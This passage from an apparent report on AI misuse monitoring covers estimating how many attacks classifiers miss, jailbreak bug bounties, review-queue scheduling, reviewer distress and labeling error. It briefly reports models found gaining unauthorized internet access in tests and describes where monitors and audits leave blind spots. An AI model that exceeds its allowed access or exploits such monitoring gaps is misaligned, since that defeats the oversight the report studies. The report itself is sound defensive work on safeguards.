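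The objection also affects how an operator can count misses. If two detectors make independent errors, the operator can use their overlap to estimate how many attacks both missed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose reviewers confirm that the second detector caught 90% of the 780 attacks the first one flagged, plus 88 that the first one missed. If the second detector also caught 90% of the first one's misses, there would be 88/0.9, or about 98, of them. In the example there are 220, so the second detector caught only 40%. The estimate is too low because attacks that fool one detector tend to fool the other. An operator should treat the estimate as a minimum unless it has good reason to think the errors are unrelated.

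A new detector can also search old traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search through records of Anthropic's own tests, too many for people to read, for cases where a model had gained unauthorized access to the internet. The search found four, including one from January that had gone unnoticed until August. Constantin reports that in the review of contractor chats described earlier, Anthropic's staff also read 30 randomly chosen flagged red-teaming transcripts. Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the model had passed would have revealed more about what it missed.

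### Bounties, investigators and user reports

People who don't depend on the operator's detectors also find attacks. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan to update its real-time classifiers with data from slower monitoring, incident response, a bug bounty program and red-teaming. Its list of data sources did not include random audits of unflagged traffic.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for working attacks. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimated that a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a good one. A universal jailbreak is worth more than a single miss because it reveals a whole method. At an assumed $1 per review, each miss found in the running example would cost about $45,000 with a random audit and about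 $65 with the risk-based sample.

The payment rules determine which attacks people report. In an earlier public challenge run by Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. A program that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives the other 335 little reason to report what they found, even though a real attacker might need just one answer. People who plan to use an attack also have a strong reason to keep it secret rather than report it for money and credit.

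For cyber misuse, Anthropic has a separate program on the platform HackerOne, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. That makes it hard to compare submissions or decide which ones to add to the training data.

Bounties can also test the operator's offline monitors, and this use may be more valuable than the jailbreaks themselves. The operator knows which accounts belong to participants, so it can check how many of their successful attacks the monitors flagged. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of attacks that bounty hunters use. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a plan to run this check continuously.

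Threat intelligence covers some attackers who would never enter a bounty program. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked account keys, especially keys from organizations exempt from some safeguards. These firms can find methods that people post or sell, but not ones a small group keeps to itself.

Anthropic's investigators also trace misuse back to the people behind it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including suspected state-sponsored hackers and a network of fake dating apps, and says that the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It describes these cases as the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so a classifier trained mainly on published cases like these would see too many elaborate operations. All but one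 of the cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. Attackers may have had less success with the stronger models, or investigators may have been slower to catch attackers using them, but the cases alone don't show which explanation is right.

User reports are easy to collect. In the model of predictive policing described earlier, a modest number of reports from residents did a lot to correct skewed patrols. But on Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of harmful content and confirmed reports. Many people don't report the harmful content they see, and some were looking for it. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because the only person who sees an exchange is often the one misusing the chatbot. Reports can reveal scams and fake sexual images, because those have victims who may notice, but nobody is likely to report their own request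 for help with a nerve agent.

### Privacy and retention limits

Every method that involves reading unflagged traffic requires the operator to keep that traffic and have permission to read it. Most people whose conversations are sampled in a random audit have done nothing suspicious, so the audit is harder to justify to them than a review of flagged exchanges. Anthropic's consumer policy on training with flagged conversations doesn't obviously cover conversations picked at random.

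The rules are strictest for business customers. Many of them have had zero data retention, under which Anthropic checks each request as it arrives and keeps nothing. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. It stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems look for patterns across requests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read these conversations. Even the case files customers receive about detected threats contain no prompts or responses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

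So Anthropic can still detect misuse in this traffic but can't label it. If 3 million of the 10 million exchanges in the example came under such terms, they would have no chance of being selected for an audit, and weighting could not correct for their absence. The audit would describe only the other 7 million. Business traffic isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

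Customers could partly solve this problem by auditing their own traffic. Their staff could read a random sample chosen by the operator's software and report only how many exchanges they read and how many were harmful. The operator could then estimate how many attacks the classifier missed without seeing any text, though it would get no new training examples and would depend on each customer's interpretation of the policy. Having a model read the exchanges first also reduces how much private or disturbing material people have to see, which Dobi and colleagues give as one reason for their design.

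Limits on how long data is kept are a separate obstacle. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had finished a planned internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. The 30-day retention it introduced with Fable 5 is long enough for a daily or monthly audit but too short for many searches with newer detectors. The January incident that Anthropic found in August was in records of its own tests, which would have been deleted by March under a 30-day limit.

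## How much review a team can handle

Audits and new detectors add to a review queue that may already be too long. In the running example, the classifier flags 10,779 exchanges a day. If one person can review 300 a day, the operator needs 36 reviewers for the flags alone. A team of 20 can review only 6,000, so its backlog grows by 4,779 a day.

Even 36 reviewers are too few in practice, because they can do 10,800 reviews a day, only 21 more than needed. If one reviewer is sick for a day, the team needs two weeks to catch up. If flags run 10% above normal for a week, the team falls about 7,400 reviews behind and needs almost a year to catch up. A team of 40 would get through the same week with no backlog. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the general condition that the queue stays under control only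 if cases arrive more slowly than the reviewers together can clear them. When reviewers are scarce, the paper's system allows more model errors so that fewer cases go to people.

Hiring a fixed number of reviewers each month can't keep up indefinitely with traffic that grows by a fixed percentage. Suppose flags grow 5% a month, and the operator starts with 40 reviewers and adds two every month. Flags exceed the team's capacity in month 12. Starting with 60 reviewers would postpone this to month 22, while halving the growth rate would postpone it to month 61. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves a general version of this result. A one-off cut in false alarms, like a one-off round of hiring, only delays the shortfall.

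### What a backlog does to the labels

Suppose the 20 reviewers always read the oldest exchange first. After 30 days, about 143,000 exchanges are waiting, and the reviewers are reading exchanges from 13 days earlier. If the operator deletes exchanges after 30 days, the delay grows until about day 68. From then on, every new label describes a month-old exchange, and the operator deletes 44% of flagged exchanges before anyone reads them.

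Late labels also delay the response to new attacks. In the earlier example, misses rose from 220 to 475 a day when attackers shifted to family B. If labels took a month to arrive, the operator would miss about 7,650 extra attacks before it received any labels for traffic after the shift.

Reading the highest-scoring flags first finds the most attacks, but it skews the labels further toward the attacks the classifier already detects best. Suppose the top 6,000 flags contain 740 of the 760 flagged attacks from family A and 4 of the 20 from family B. The ratio of A to B is 38 to 1 among all flagged attacks but 185 to 1 in the labels. If the team instead reads 6,000 flags at random each day and drops the rest, no backlog forms. It finds only about 434 attacks, but 11 of them are from B, and the ratio stays at 38 to 1. The operator can also split the team, with some reviewers reading the highest-scoring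 flags and the rest reading a random sample.

Social media platforms face the same choice. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three orders in which platforms review posts. The first starts with the posts most likely to break the rules. The other two rank posts by that likelihood multiplied by either recent views or predicted future views, so reviewers see mostly popular posts, including some that are probably harmless.

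Their own method sometimes delays a review to get more information. A new video may spread widely or get few views, so a reviewer can handle another post first and return once the view count shows which. In simulations with real YouTube view histories and invented violation probabilities, the method needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to prevent the same number of harmful views. Chats have no view counts, but an account's next few exchanges might settle a doubtful case.

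### Two fixed thresholds

Platforms typically send only uncertain cases to human reviewers. The system acts automatically on anything that scores above an upper threshold, ignores anything below a lower one, and queues the rest for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes roughly this practice at Meta. It cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

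One fault of this rule is that an uncertain score doesn't always mean a review is valuable. Suppose half the exchanges in one group are harmful, and a miss and a false alarm each count as a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.5 per exchange whether the classifier blocks or allows them. In a second group, only 1% are harmful, but each miss counts as a loss of 100, while a false alarm still counts as 1. The average loss there is 1 per exchange if the classifier allows them and 0.99 if it blocks them, so a review is worth about twice as much as in the first group. A rule based on the score alone would review the first group and not the second.

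Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the length of the queue. On busy days they admit more cases than the team can read, and on quiet days reviewers sit idle while cases just outside the range go unread. Lykouris and Weng show that in the worst case, a fixed rule that excludes any type of post does no better than having no reviewers, because all the traffic might be of that type. Mistakes outside the range can also persist through retraining, as described earlier, including false alarms that the system blocks with high confidence.

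### Weighing each case against the queue

Lykouris and Weng's alternative, BACID, sends a case to reviewers when the expected loss from leaving it to the classifier outweighs the harm of a longer queue. It sorts posts into types using features available to the classifier. For each type, it compares the average loss per period from leaving such posts up with the loss from removing them. The smaller of the two is *r*, the loss that remains even under the better of the two decisions.

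BACID multiplies *r* by the post's lifetime *ℓ*, the number of periods over which a wrong decision would keep doing damage. It then counts *Q*, the posts of the same type already waiting, and admits the new one if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*, where *β* = 1/√(*K* × *ℓ*max),

*K* is the number of post types and *ℓ*max is the longest lifetime. When a reviewer is free, the system picks the type whose queue length times review speed is largest and sends the reviewer the oldest post of that type.

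If both groups above have a lifetime of 10,000 periods, *β* is about 0.007. The system then admits cases from the half-harmful group until about 35 are waiting, and from the group with rare but damaging attacks until about 70 are. As a queue grows, the system admits new cases only if their expected loss is larger. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives a similar pattern for people who check AI-written drafts. They should check fewer when the queue is long and more when an undetected error would do a lot of damage.

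A chat has no audience, so an AI company would need its own version of the lifetime. It could use how long a wrong verdict would leave an attacker with access or a legitimate user blocked. It should also record each day's rule for admitting cases to review, because labels from busy days will cover a narrower set of cases.

Lykouris and Weng measure regret against an idealized planner that has the same review capacity and knows how harmful each type of post is. If a system sends reviewers no posts, or all of them, its average regret can grow in proportion to the lifetime of posts. BACID's average regret grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so a lifetime 100 times longer raises the limit only tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that for every fixed, non-random policy, there is a setting where regret grows at least as fast as the square root.

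In a simulation of 500,000 periods, reviewers could handle 75% of posts most of the time and 17% during regular shortages. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changes in arrivals and staffing. Saketos and colleagues likewise found that accounting for the queue helped greatly when reviewers were slow, but not at all when they answered immediately.

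### Reserving capacity for useful labels

To use BACID, an operator has to know how harmful each type is, and in practice has to learn this from labels. One approach is to use the highest loss that is plausible given the labels so far, which favors reviewing unfamiliar types. This approach resembles the pessimistic rule from Saketos and colleagues, and it can fail when types compete for the same reviewers.

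In Lykouris and Weng's counterexample, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos have much shorter lifetimes. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never reach a video. Without any labels for videos, the system keeps its starting estimate and leaves them all up.

For such cases, the learning version, OLBACID, adds a priority queue that holds one post at a time. Until the labels show clearly enough whether a type is harmful or harmless on average, the system uses this queue for posts of that type, and reviewers read them before anything else. The number of posts sent to this queue grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

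Learning adds to the regret, but this extra regret shrinks toward zero as the system runs. Another version learns from features that types share and groups types that take similar time to review. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of types grows, which matters for chats because they vary so much.

In a simulation of 100,000 periods based on the counterexample, the simpler learning rule never sent a video for review, while OLBACID learned early that most of the videos were harmful. OLBACID's advantage depended on the videos' lifetimes. With very short-lived videos, mistakes did little harm, and with longer-lived ones, the simpler rule began to send videos for review too.

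These results assume that human labels are always right, but reviewers make mistakes. Errors would matter most in the priority queue, where a few labels can determine how the system treats a whole type. Like the rule from Saketos and colleagues, OLBACID doesn't recheck types that attackers move into later and would miss most of family B unless some feature set those attacks apart.

### Ways to reduce the load

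An operator can also give reviewers less to read, but every method removes something from the training data.

Grouping near-duplicates probably does the least damage. If 400 flagged exchanges use the same jailbreak text, a reviewer can read one and apply the label to all of them, but a wrong label is then repeated 400 times. The operator loses the variation within the group and, unless it records the group's size, loses track of how common the attack is. Some groups will also mix harmful and harmless exchanges, because two prompts can share a long template and differ in a single harmful line, so reviewers should read several exchanges from each large group.

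Reviewing whole accounts can settle dozens of flags at once and reveal patterns that no single exchange shows. But the verdict covers the whole account, so it can be wrong for individual exchanges. If a user made three harmful requests in 50 exchanges, labeling all 50 as harmful would add 47 errors to the training data. If reviewers start with accounts that have several flags, the training data also leaves out most one-off requests.

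A screening model can save far more work. Suppose it checks all 10,779 flagged exchanges, passes on 95% of the attacks, and clears 80% of the false alarms. Reviewers then get 741 attacks and about 2,000 harmless exchanges a day, which ten people can handle. The training data loses 39 attacks a day, probably unusual ones, and about 8,000 human-confirmed false alarms that could have helped train the classifier to flag fewer harmless exchanges. One more reviewer could read 300 of the cleared exchanges at random each day and would find one or two attacks, far more than in a random sample of unflagged traffic of the same size.

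Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce the number of flags, but the worst for training. Cutting them to 6,000 this way produces the same skewed labels as reading the highest scores first, with four attacks from B a day. The team also can't tell from the new labels whether to go back to the old threshold. If the same threshold controls blocking, another 36 attacks a day get through. Separate thresholds for blocking and review would at least prevent that.

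### Pace and distress

A reviewer who completes 300 reviews in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 96 seconds for each. That may be enough for a short prompt but not for a long session with an AI agent. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had moderated content for Meta or TikTok in Africa. One described a quota of about 20 reported videos an hour. At that pace, the operator in the example would need 68 reviewers instead of 36. The same moderator described refreshing an empty queue to keep up a required "utilization rate", which measures activity rather than label quality.

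Abdelkadir and colleagues also surveyed 134 moderators and found that 55% had severe or moderate-to-severe psychological distress. The moderators averaged 21.9 on a scale where the general population averages 9.9. They were recruited through moderators' online groups, which may have attracted people with worse experiences, and all the Meta moderators in the sample had already left the job. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* covers 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. They averaged 10.7 on the same scale, close to the general population. The gap suggests that working conditions matter a great deal, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

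Clinical interviews can produce different results from questionnaires. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators, mostly outside the United States, and found that 26% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% scored above the cutoff for depression. In a separate US group of 19 moderators, five scored above the PTSD cutoff on a questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. They still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than those of 26 data labelers and technical support workers.

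Researchers disagree about how much the amount of exposure affects mental health. Abdelkadir and colleagues found more distress among people who saw disturbing material more often, as did an earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, daily hours of exposure didn't predict the severity of PTSD or depression, but a poor workplace culture did predict depression. However, their analysis adjusted for distress from intrusive memories of the material. Exposure may cause that distress, so the adjustment could hide part of the effect of exposure.

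Employers' support programs often fall short. Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that counselors passed private conversations on to managers, and one estimated that two therapists could see only 42 of more than 200 people on a shift. A tool that grayed out parts of images to protect reviewers also made violations easier to miss, which can make labels worse. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) concludes that researchers still can't measure reviewers' mental health well enough to evaluate workplace improvements.

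Most of this evidence comes from social media, where moderators see graphic images and video. Reviewers of AI chats read more text, and a request about nerve agents may be dangerous without being upsetting. But chats can also include child abuse and detailed violence. *When Testing AI Tests Us* warns of similar risks for red-teamers, who have to think up harmful requests as well as read the results.

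Reducing the queue can expose each reviewer to more harmful content. In the running example, 36 reviewers each see about 22 harmful exchanges a day among hundreds of false alarms. With the screening model, ten reviewers see 74 each. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, and keeping everyone at 22 would take about 34 reviewers, nearly as many as before. Each would read only about 80 exchanges a day, though, so they would have six minutes for each one instead of 96 seconds.

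## How reviewers label and how often they are wrong

Even careful reviewers mislabel some exchanges. Because most flagged exchanges are harmless, a small error rate can produce almost as many false "harmful" labels as correct ones.

### What the reviewer has to decide

Most policies sort requests by subject and by how dangerous an answer would be. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) sets out such a policy for biology. Under this policy, models should refuse nearly everyone who asks how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. They can discuss virus engineering in detail with verified researchers, and they should answer basic or widely known biology questions for anyone, even on a dangerous topic. A reviewer has to know who is asking, because a detailed question about virus engineering is allowed from a verified researcher but not from an anonymous account.

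Fifteen experts wrote the policy's 542 test prompts, keeping only prompts on which they reached consensus after three rounds of review. A company's reviewers can't exclude contested requests this way, because users keep sending them.

Security requests are harder to sort, because a program that proves a flaw exists can help both defenders and attackers. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) had three security experts score 430 requests for such programs from 1 to 4. A 1 means the program only shows that the flaw is real, and a 4 means it works as an attack as is or with trivial changes. The experts had to ignore any stated purpose, such as research, and score the least dangerous program that would satisfy the request. If they were still unsure, they considered how much skill someone would need to turn the program into an attack.

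In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), by contrast, three experts sorted requests partly by whether the user seemed to have authorization, and put unclear cases in an ambiguous category. If reviewers ignore the stated purpose, attackers can't get past them by lying about it, but the reviewers also label more requests from honest security testers as harmful. Whichever rule the operator picks, all its reviewers have to use the same one.

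Reviewers also need to know whether they are judging the prompt, the reply or both. If a model refuses a request for a nerve agent, the prompt is harmful but the exchange may not be. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 exchanges as a whole. Their verdicts matched the labels for the prompts alone only 61% and 57% of the time, mostly because models had answered malicious prompts safely. Operators can use both judgments if they record them separately.

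Some exchanges are hard to judge even when read in full. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists types of exchange that split a panel of language models, including hypothetical scenarios and replies that look like refusals but help. The panel split almost evenly on a question about how much it costs to pay off the referee of a girls' soccer match.

An "unsure" option lets reviewers pass such cases on instead of guessing, but they use it for only a few of them. Saebo and colleagues' experts chose "Uncertain" in 24 of 1,290 votes, or about 2%, yet any two of them gave the same score only 52.5% of the time.

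An operator needs more than one person to label the same exchange to find disputed cases, and someone then has to settle them. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutors, pairs of reviewers discussed their disagreements and took the unresolved ones to a senior researcher. Where three people voted, the senior researcher had to settle only the 4.2% of cases in which all three differed. Saebo and colleagues used the majority score. When there was no majority, they used the average and rounded ties toward the most senior expert's vote.

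Leaving out disputed cases takes less work than resolving them, but it distorts the data. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, reviewers disagreed on 143 of 525 exchanges. An adjudicator judged 40% of these harmful, compared with 17.5% of the undisputed exchanges, so leaving out the disputed ones would have removed nearly half of the harmful examples.

### Measuring agreement

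To check consistency, operators can have two reviewers label the same sample. The published totals for the two people who judged the 1,050 exchanges work out to this table:

| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

They agreed on 972 exchanges, or 92.6%. But both called most exchanges harmless, so they would often have agreed by luck. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, both would have chosen "harmful" for 1.5% of exchanges and "harmless" for 76.4%, which makes a chance agreement of 77.9%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the reviewers closed:

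*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.926 − 0.779)/(1 − 0.779) = 0.66.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.66 substantial agreement. But of the 171 exchanges that at least one reviewer called harmful, both reviewers called only 93 (54%) harmful.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly everything belongs to one class. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five judges all labeled each of 320 prompts as a request for code, and kappa was 1. On another set of 473 prompts, every prompt also got the same consensus label, yet kappa was about zero. A few dissenting votes probably explain the difference. When almost every label is the same, chance agreement is close to 100%, so even one dissenting vote can lower the observed agreement to about the level expected by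 chance. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) also uses a second statistic for this reason. An operator would have this problem when auditing unflagged traffic, where almost every label is "harmless".

Having two people label every item is expensive, so some teams measure agreement on a sample and then use one reviewer per item for the rest. For *SalamahBench* (2026), two people labeled the same 500 Arabic prompts and agreed 94.4% of the time on whether they were harmful (kappa 0.82). A single person then labeled each of the other 10,254 prompts. At the same rate of disagreement, a second reviewer would have disputed about 570 of those labels.

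Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. For example, two reviewers who both treat any mention of a toxin as harmful will make the same mistakes. To measure accuracy, an operator can mix gold items, which experts have already labeled, into the queue without telling reviewers.

### What small error rates do to the training data

Suppose the reviewers in the running example read all 10,779 flags and recognize 90% of harmful exchanges and 95% of harmless ones.

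| | Really harmful | Really harmless | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled harmful | 702 | 500 | 42% |
| Labeled harmless | 78 | 9,499 | 0.8% |

So 42% of the examples labeled as attacks in the next classifier's training data are harmless, even though overall accuracy is 94.6%. This happens because attacks are rare, which is also why most of the classifier's flags are false alarms.

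The remedy that takes the least work is a second review of only the 1,202 exchanges labeled harmful, which would take four people about a day. If the second reviewers' errors are unrelated to the first reviewers', they will confirm 632 of the 702 attacks but only 25 of the 500 false labels, and the share of harmful labels that are false will drop to about 4%. But they will also reject 70 real attacks, bringing the total lost to 148 of the original 780. Third reviewers could settle the 545 disputes. They would restore 63 attacks but also let in another 24 false labels, raising the false share to about 7%.

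In practice, reviewers' errors are often correlated, because reviewers follow the same instructions, have had similar training, and may see the same classifier score. Suppose 200 of the 500 false labels come from a badly worded rule that leads every reviewer to the same mistake. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but the second review now confirms 209 false labels instead of 25, and the share of positive examples that are mislabeled rises from 4% to 25%.

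Agreement would also rise. If two reviewers each read the whole queue, kappa would be 0.49 with unrelated errors and 0.66 with the shared ones. An operator that judged its labels by kappa would think the bad rule had improved them. Second reviewers should therefore not see the first label, and it helps if their background differs from the first reviewer's, as when a chemist checks a generalist's work.

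Reviewers who can see the classifier's score may defer to it, a habit known as automation bias. Every exchange in the queue scored high enough to be flagged, so deferring means labeling the exchange harmful. If reviewers deferred on just one exchange in ten and read the rest as carefully as before, 67% of the harmful labels would be wrong instead of 42%. The next classifier would also be trained partly on the current one's outputs.

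There are few measurements of how often safety reviewers defer to a score, but Saebo and colleagues' labeling tool suggests a way to get them. It shows a model's output only if the expert asks, and it records whether the expert looked before voting. Experts probably ask more often about hard cases, so a fairer test would show the score on a random half of the exchanges and compare the labels from the two halves. Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that the classifier flagged every exchange they see. Mixing in unflagged exchanges from an audit sample would weaken that cue.

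### How rarity changes people's judgment

Only 7% of the flagged exchanges in the example are harmful, and people judge differently when what they are looking for is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or normal. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

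Majority votes made this slightly worse. Three independent reviewers who each recognize 90% of attacks will catch 97% by majority vote, but if each recognizes less than half, the majority vote will catch fewer attacks than a single reviewer would. Experience doesn't solve the problem either. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also miss fake IDs when fakes are rare.

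Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer after the first 200, people started calling purple dots blue. Warnings, instructions to be consistent and an offer of money did not prevent this. In another experiment, people played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

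People's knowledge of the base rate seems to explain the difference. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) report in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that people say "yes" less often and miss more targets if they get feedback on each answer or already know that the target is rare. Without either, the effect is weaker and can reverse. In their own experiments with blood cells, both novices and medical professionals became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when feedback showed them that cancer was rare, though the professionals shifted less. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar pattern with skin lesions, and the reluctance persisted into the next set of images.

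Safety reviewers could therefore err in either direction. They soon notice that most flags are false alarms, which makes them more likely to miss harmful exchanges. But they seldom find out whether a label was right, so their definition of harm could also widen. In the running example, if a wider definition led reviewers to mislabel 8% of harmless exchanges instead of 5%, 53% of the exchanges they labeled harmful would actually be harmless.

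A change to the queue could also shift reviewers' standards. The screening model described earlier would raise the harmful share of what they read from 7% to 27%, so labels assigned before and after its introduction might not be comparable.

Epping and colleagues tested remedies with 290 workers on a medical labeling platform. About 20% of the unlabeled images showed cancer cells. The platform mixed in gold images, on which workers got feedback. When half of the gold images showed cancer cells instead of 20%, workers missed fewer cancer cells but raised more false alarms.

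Another remedy asked workers for a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers adjusted each worker's answers, averaged nine of them per image, and corrected the average with

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*,

where *p* is the crowd's probability and *q* the corrected one. They chose *α* and *β* to fit the gold images. Before this correction the crowd was far too cautious, and images that it gave a 29% to 43% chance of being cancerous really were cancerous about 75% of the time. With the 20% gold images, yes-or-no votes missed 28% of cancer cells, while the corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with false alarms at around 3%.

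An AI company could likewise mix known attacks into the queue, but it would have to monitor false alarms. In the example, catching another 1% of attacks adds about eight correct labels a day, while mislabeling another 1% of harmless exchanges adds 100 incorrect ones. So encouraging reviewers to choose "harmful" more often makes sense only if someone rechecks those labels.

### Disagreement among experts

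Even experts can disagree widely about dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to rate four real biology projects. For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five risk levels. Overall, the experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did.

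Two of the eight experts who reviewed one project, which used insects to spread protective viruses among crops, wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts felt that way, a random panel of three would have a 42% chance of including none of them. Everyday reviews should produce less disagreement, because the researchers had picked borderline projects, and the experts worked alone and couldn't ask the project teams questions.

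Unclear definitions may have caused some of the disagreement. Experts and students differed sharply over a project to make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, perhaps because they disagreed on whether illegal drugs counted as a dual-use risk. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers explain exactly what harm they expect and how it would happen. They also recommend that panel members form and share their own views before any discussion, so that the most confident person doesn't sway the rest.

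Disagreement matters less when the label is only a yes or no. Saebo and colleagues treat scores of 3 and 4 as risky, and their experts agreed on whether the label was risky 82.4% of the time, even though they often chose different scores. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety agreed with kappas of about 0.7, and one was consistently stricter than the others. At these rates of disagreement, some labels would depend on who read the exchange if each one had only one reviewer.

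### People and models as labelers

Language models can label far more exchanges than people can and are sometimes about as consistent. Pinterest's model came close to human accuracy on its gold sets. On the 1,050 exchanges in the table above, Gemini agreed with the first reviewer more closely (kappa 0.83) than the two human reviewers did with each other (0.66).

Models do best when the policy is explicit. For *SciHazard* (2026), a committee of models and a group of experts graded 360 science queries by how strictly the law controls the subject and what the user seemed to want. The committee's grades agreed with the experts' at a weighted kappa of 0.96, which gives partial credit for near misses. The criteria left little to interpretation, and the graders didn't have to judge replies.

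A model can rank cases much as experts do but give them different scores. In *FUSE*, a model scored potentially harmful replies an average of 18 points higher than experts did, and the gap was smallest for the most harmful replies. An operator that applied the experts' cut-off to the model's scores would get extra false alarms, mostly on milder material.

Prompts that disguise harmful intent may also fool models more than people. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of safety labels. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of prompts. They changed "safe" to "harmful" on 18.7% of the adversarial prompts, which often hide their intent behind innocent wording, but on only 7.0% of the others.

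The main public dispute over replacing human reviewers with models in 2026 has been at Meta. In March, the company announced that it would use fewer outside moderators and more language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that models now handle about half of the requests that once went to human reviewers, and that Meta wants that share to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

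Meta bases its case for AI moderation on its own tests. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* describes early results in which models caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta has since reported smaller average gains, saying that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations.

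By contrast, employees told the *Guardian* that the models miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up, according to Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Some teams have only half to two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) see risks but also large potential benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and less disturbing work for people.

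Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions in every language, while models make 8 in English and 15 in other languages. If 90% of decisions are in English, the models average 8.7 mistakes, which is 13% fewer than people make, but in other languages they make 50% more. Results by language would show whether there is a gap like this.

Knowing the underlying error rates and who decided which decisions were mistakes would also help. Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A test that treats similar decisions as correct would therefore miss any errors the models had copied from reviewers. Meta began publishing figures on the precision of its enforcement worldwide in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), but these leave out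 missed violations.

Gains of the size Meta reports would still leave many of the harmful labels in the running example wrong. If models found 10% more attacks than the reviewers in that example and mislabeled 13% fewer harmless exchanges, the share of harmful labels that are wrong would fall from 42% to 36%. Using a model as the second reviewer might help more, since people and models probably make different mistakes. It would help less if the model were closely related to the classifier and missed the same things.

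### Which errors the classifier learns

A classifier can cope with many wrong labels if the errors are random, as a tired reviewer's slips may roughly be. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, whatever the content. If a share *h* of some type of exchange is harmful, the share that reviewers label harmful is

0.9*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*) = 0.05 + 0.85*h*.

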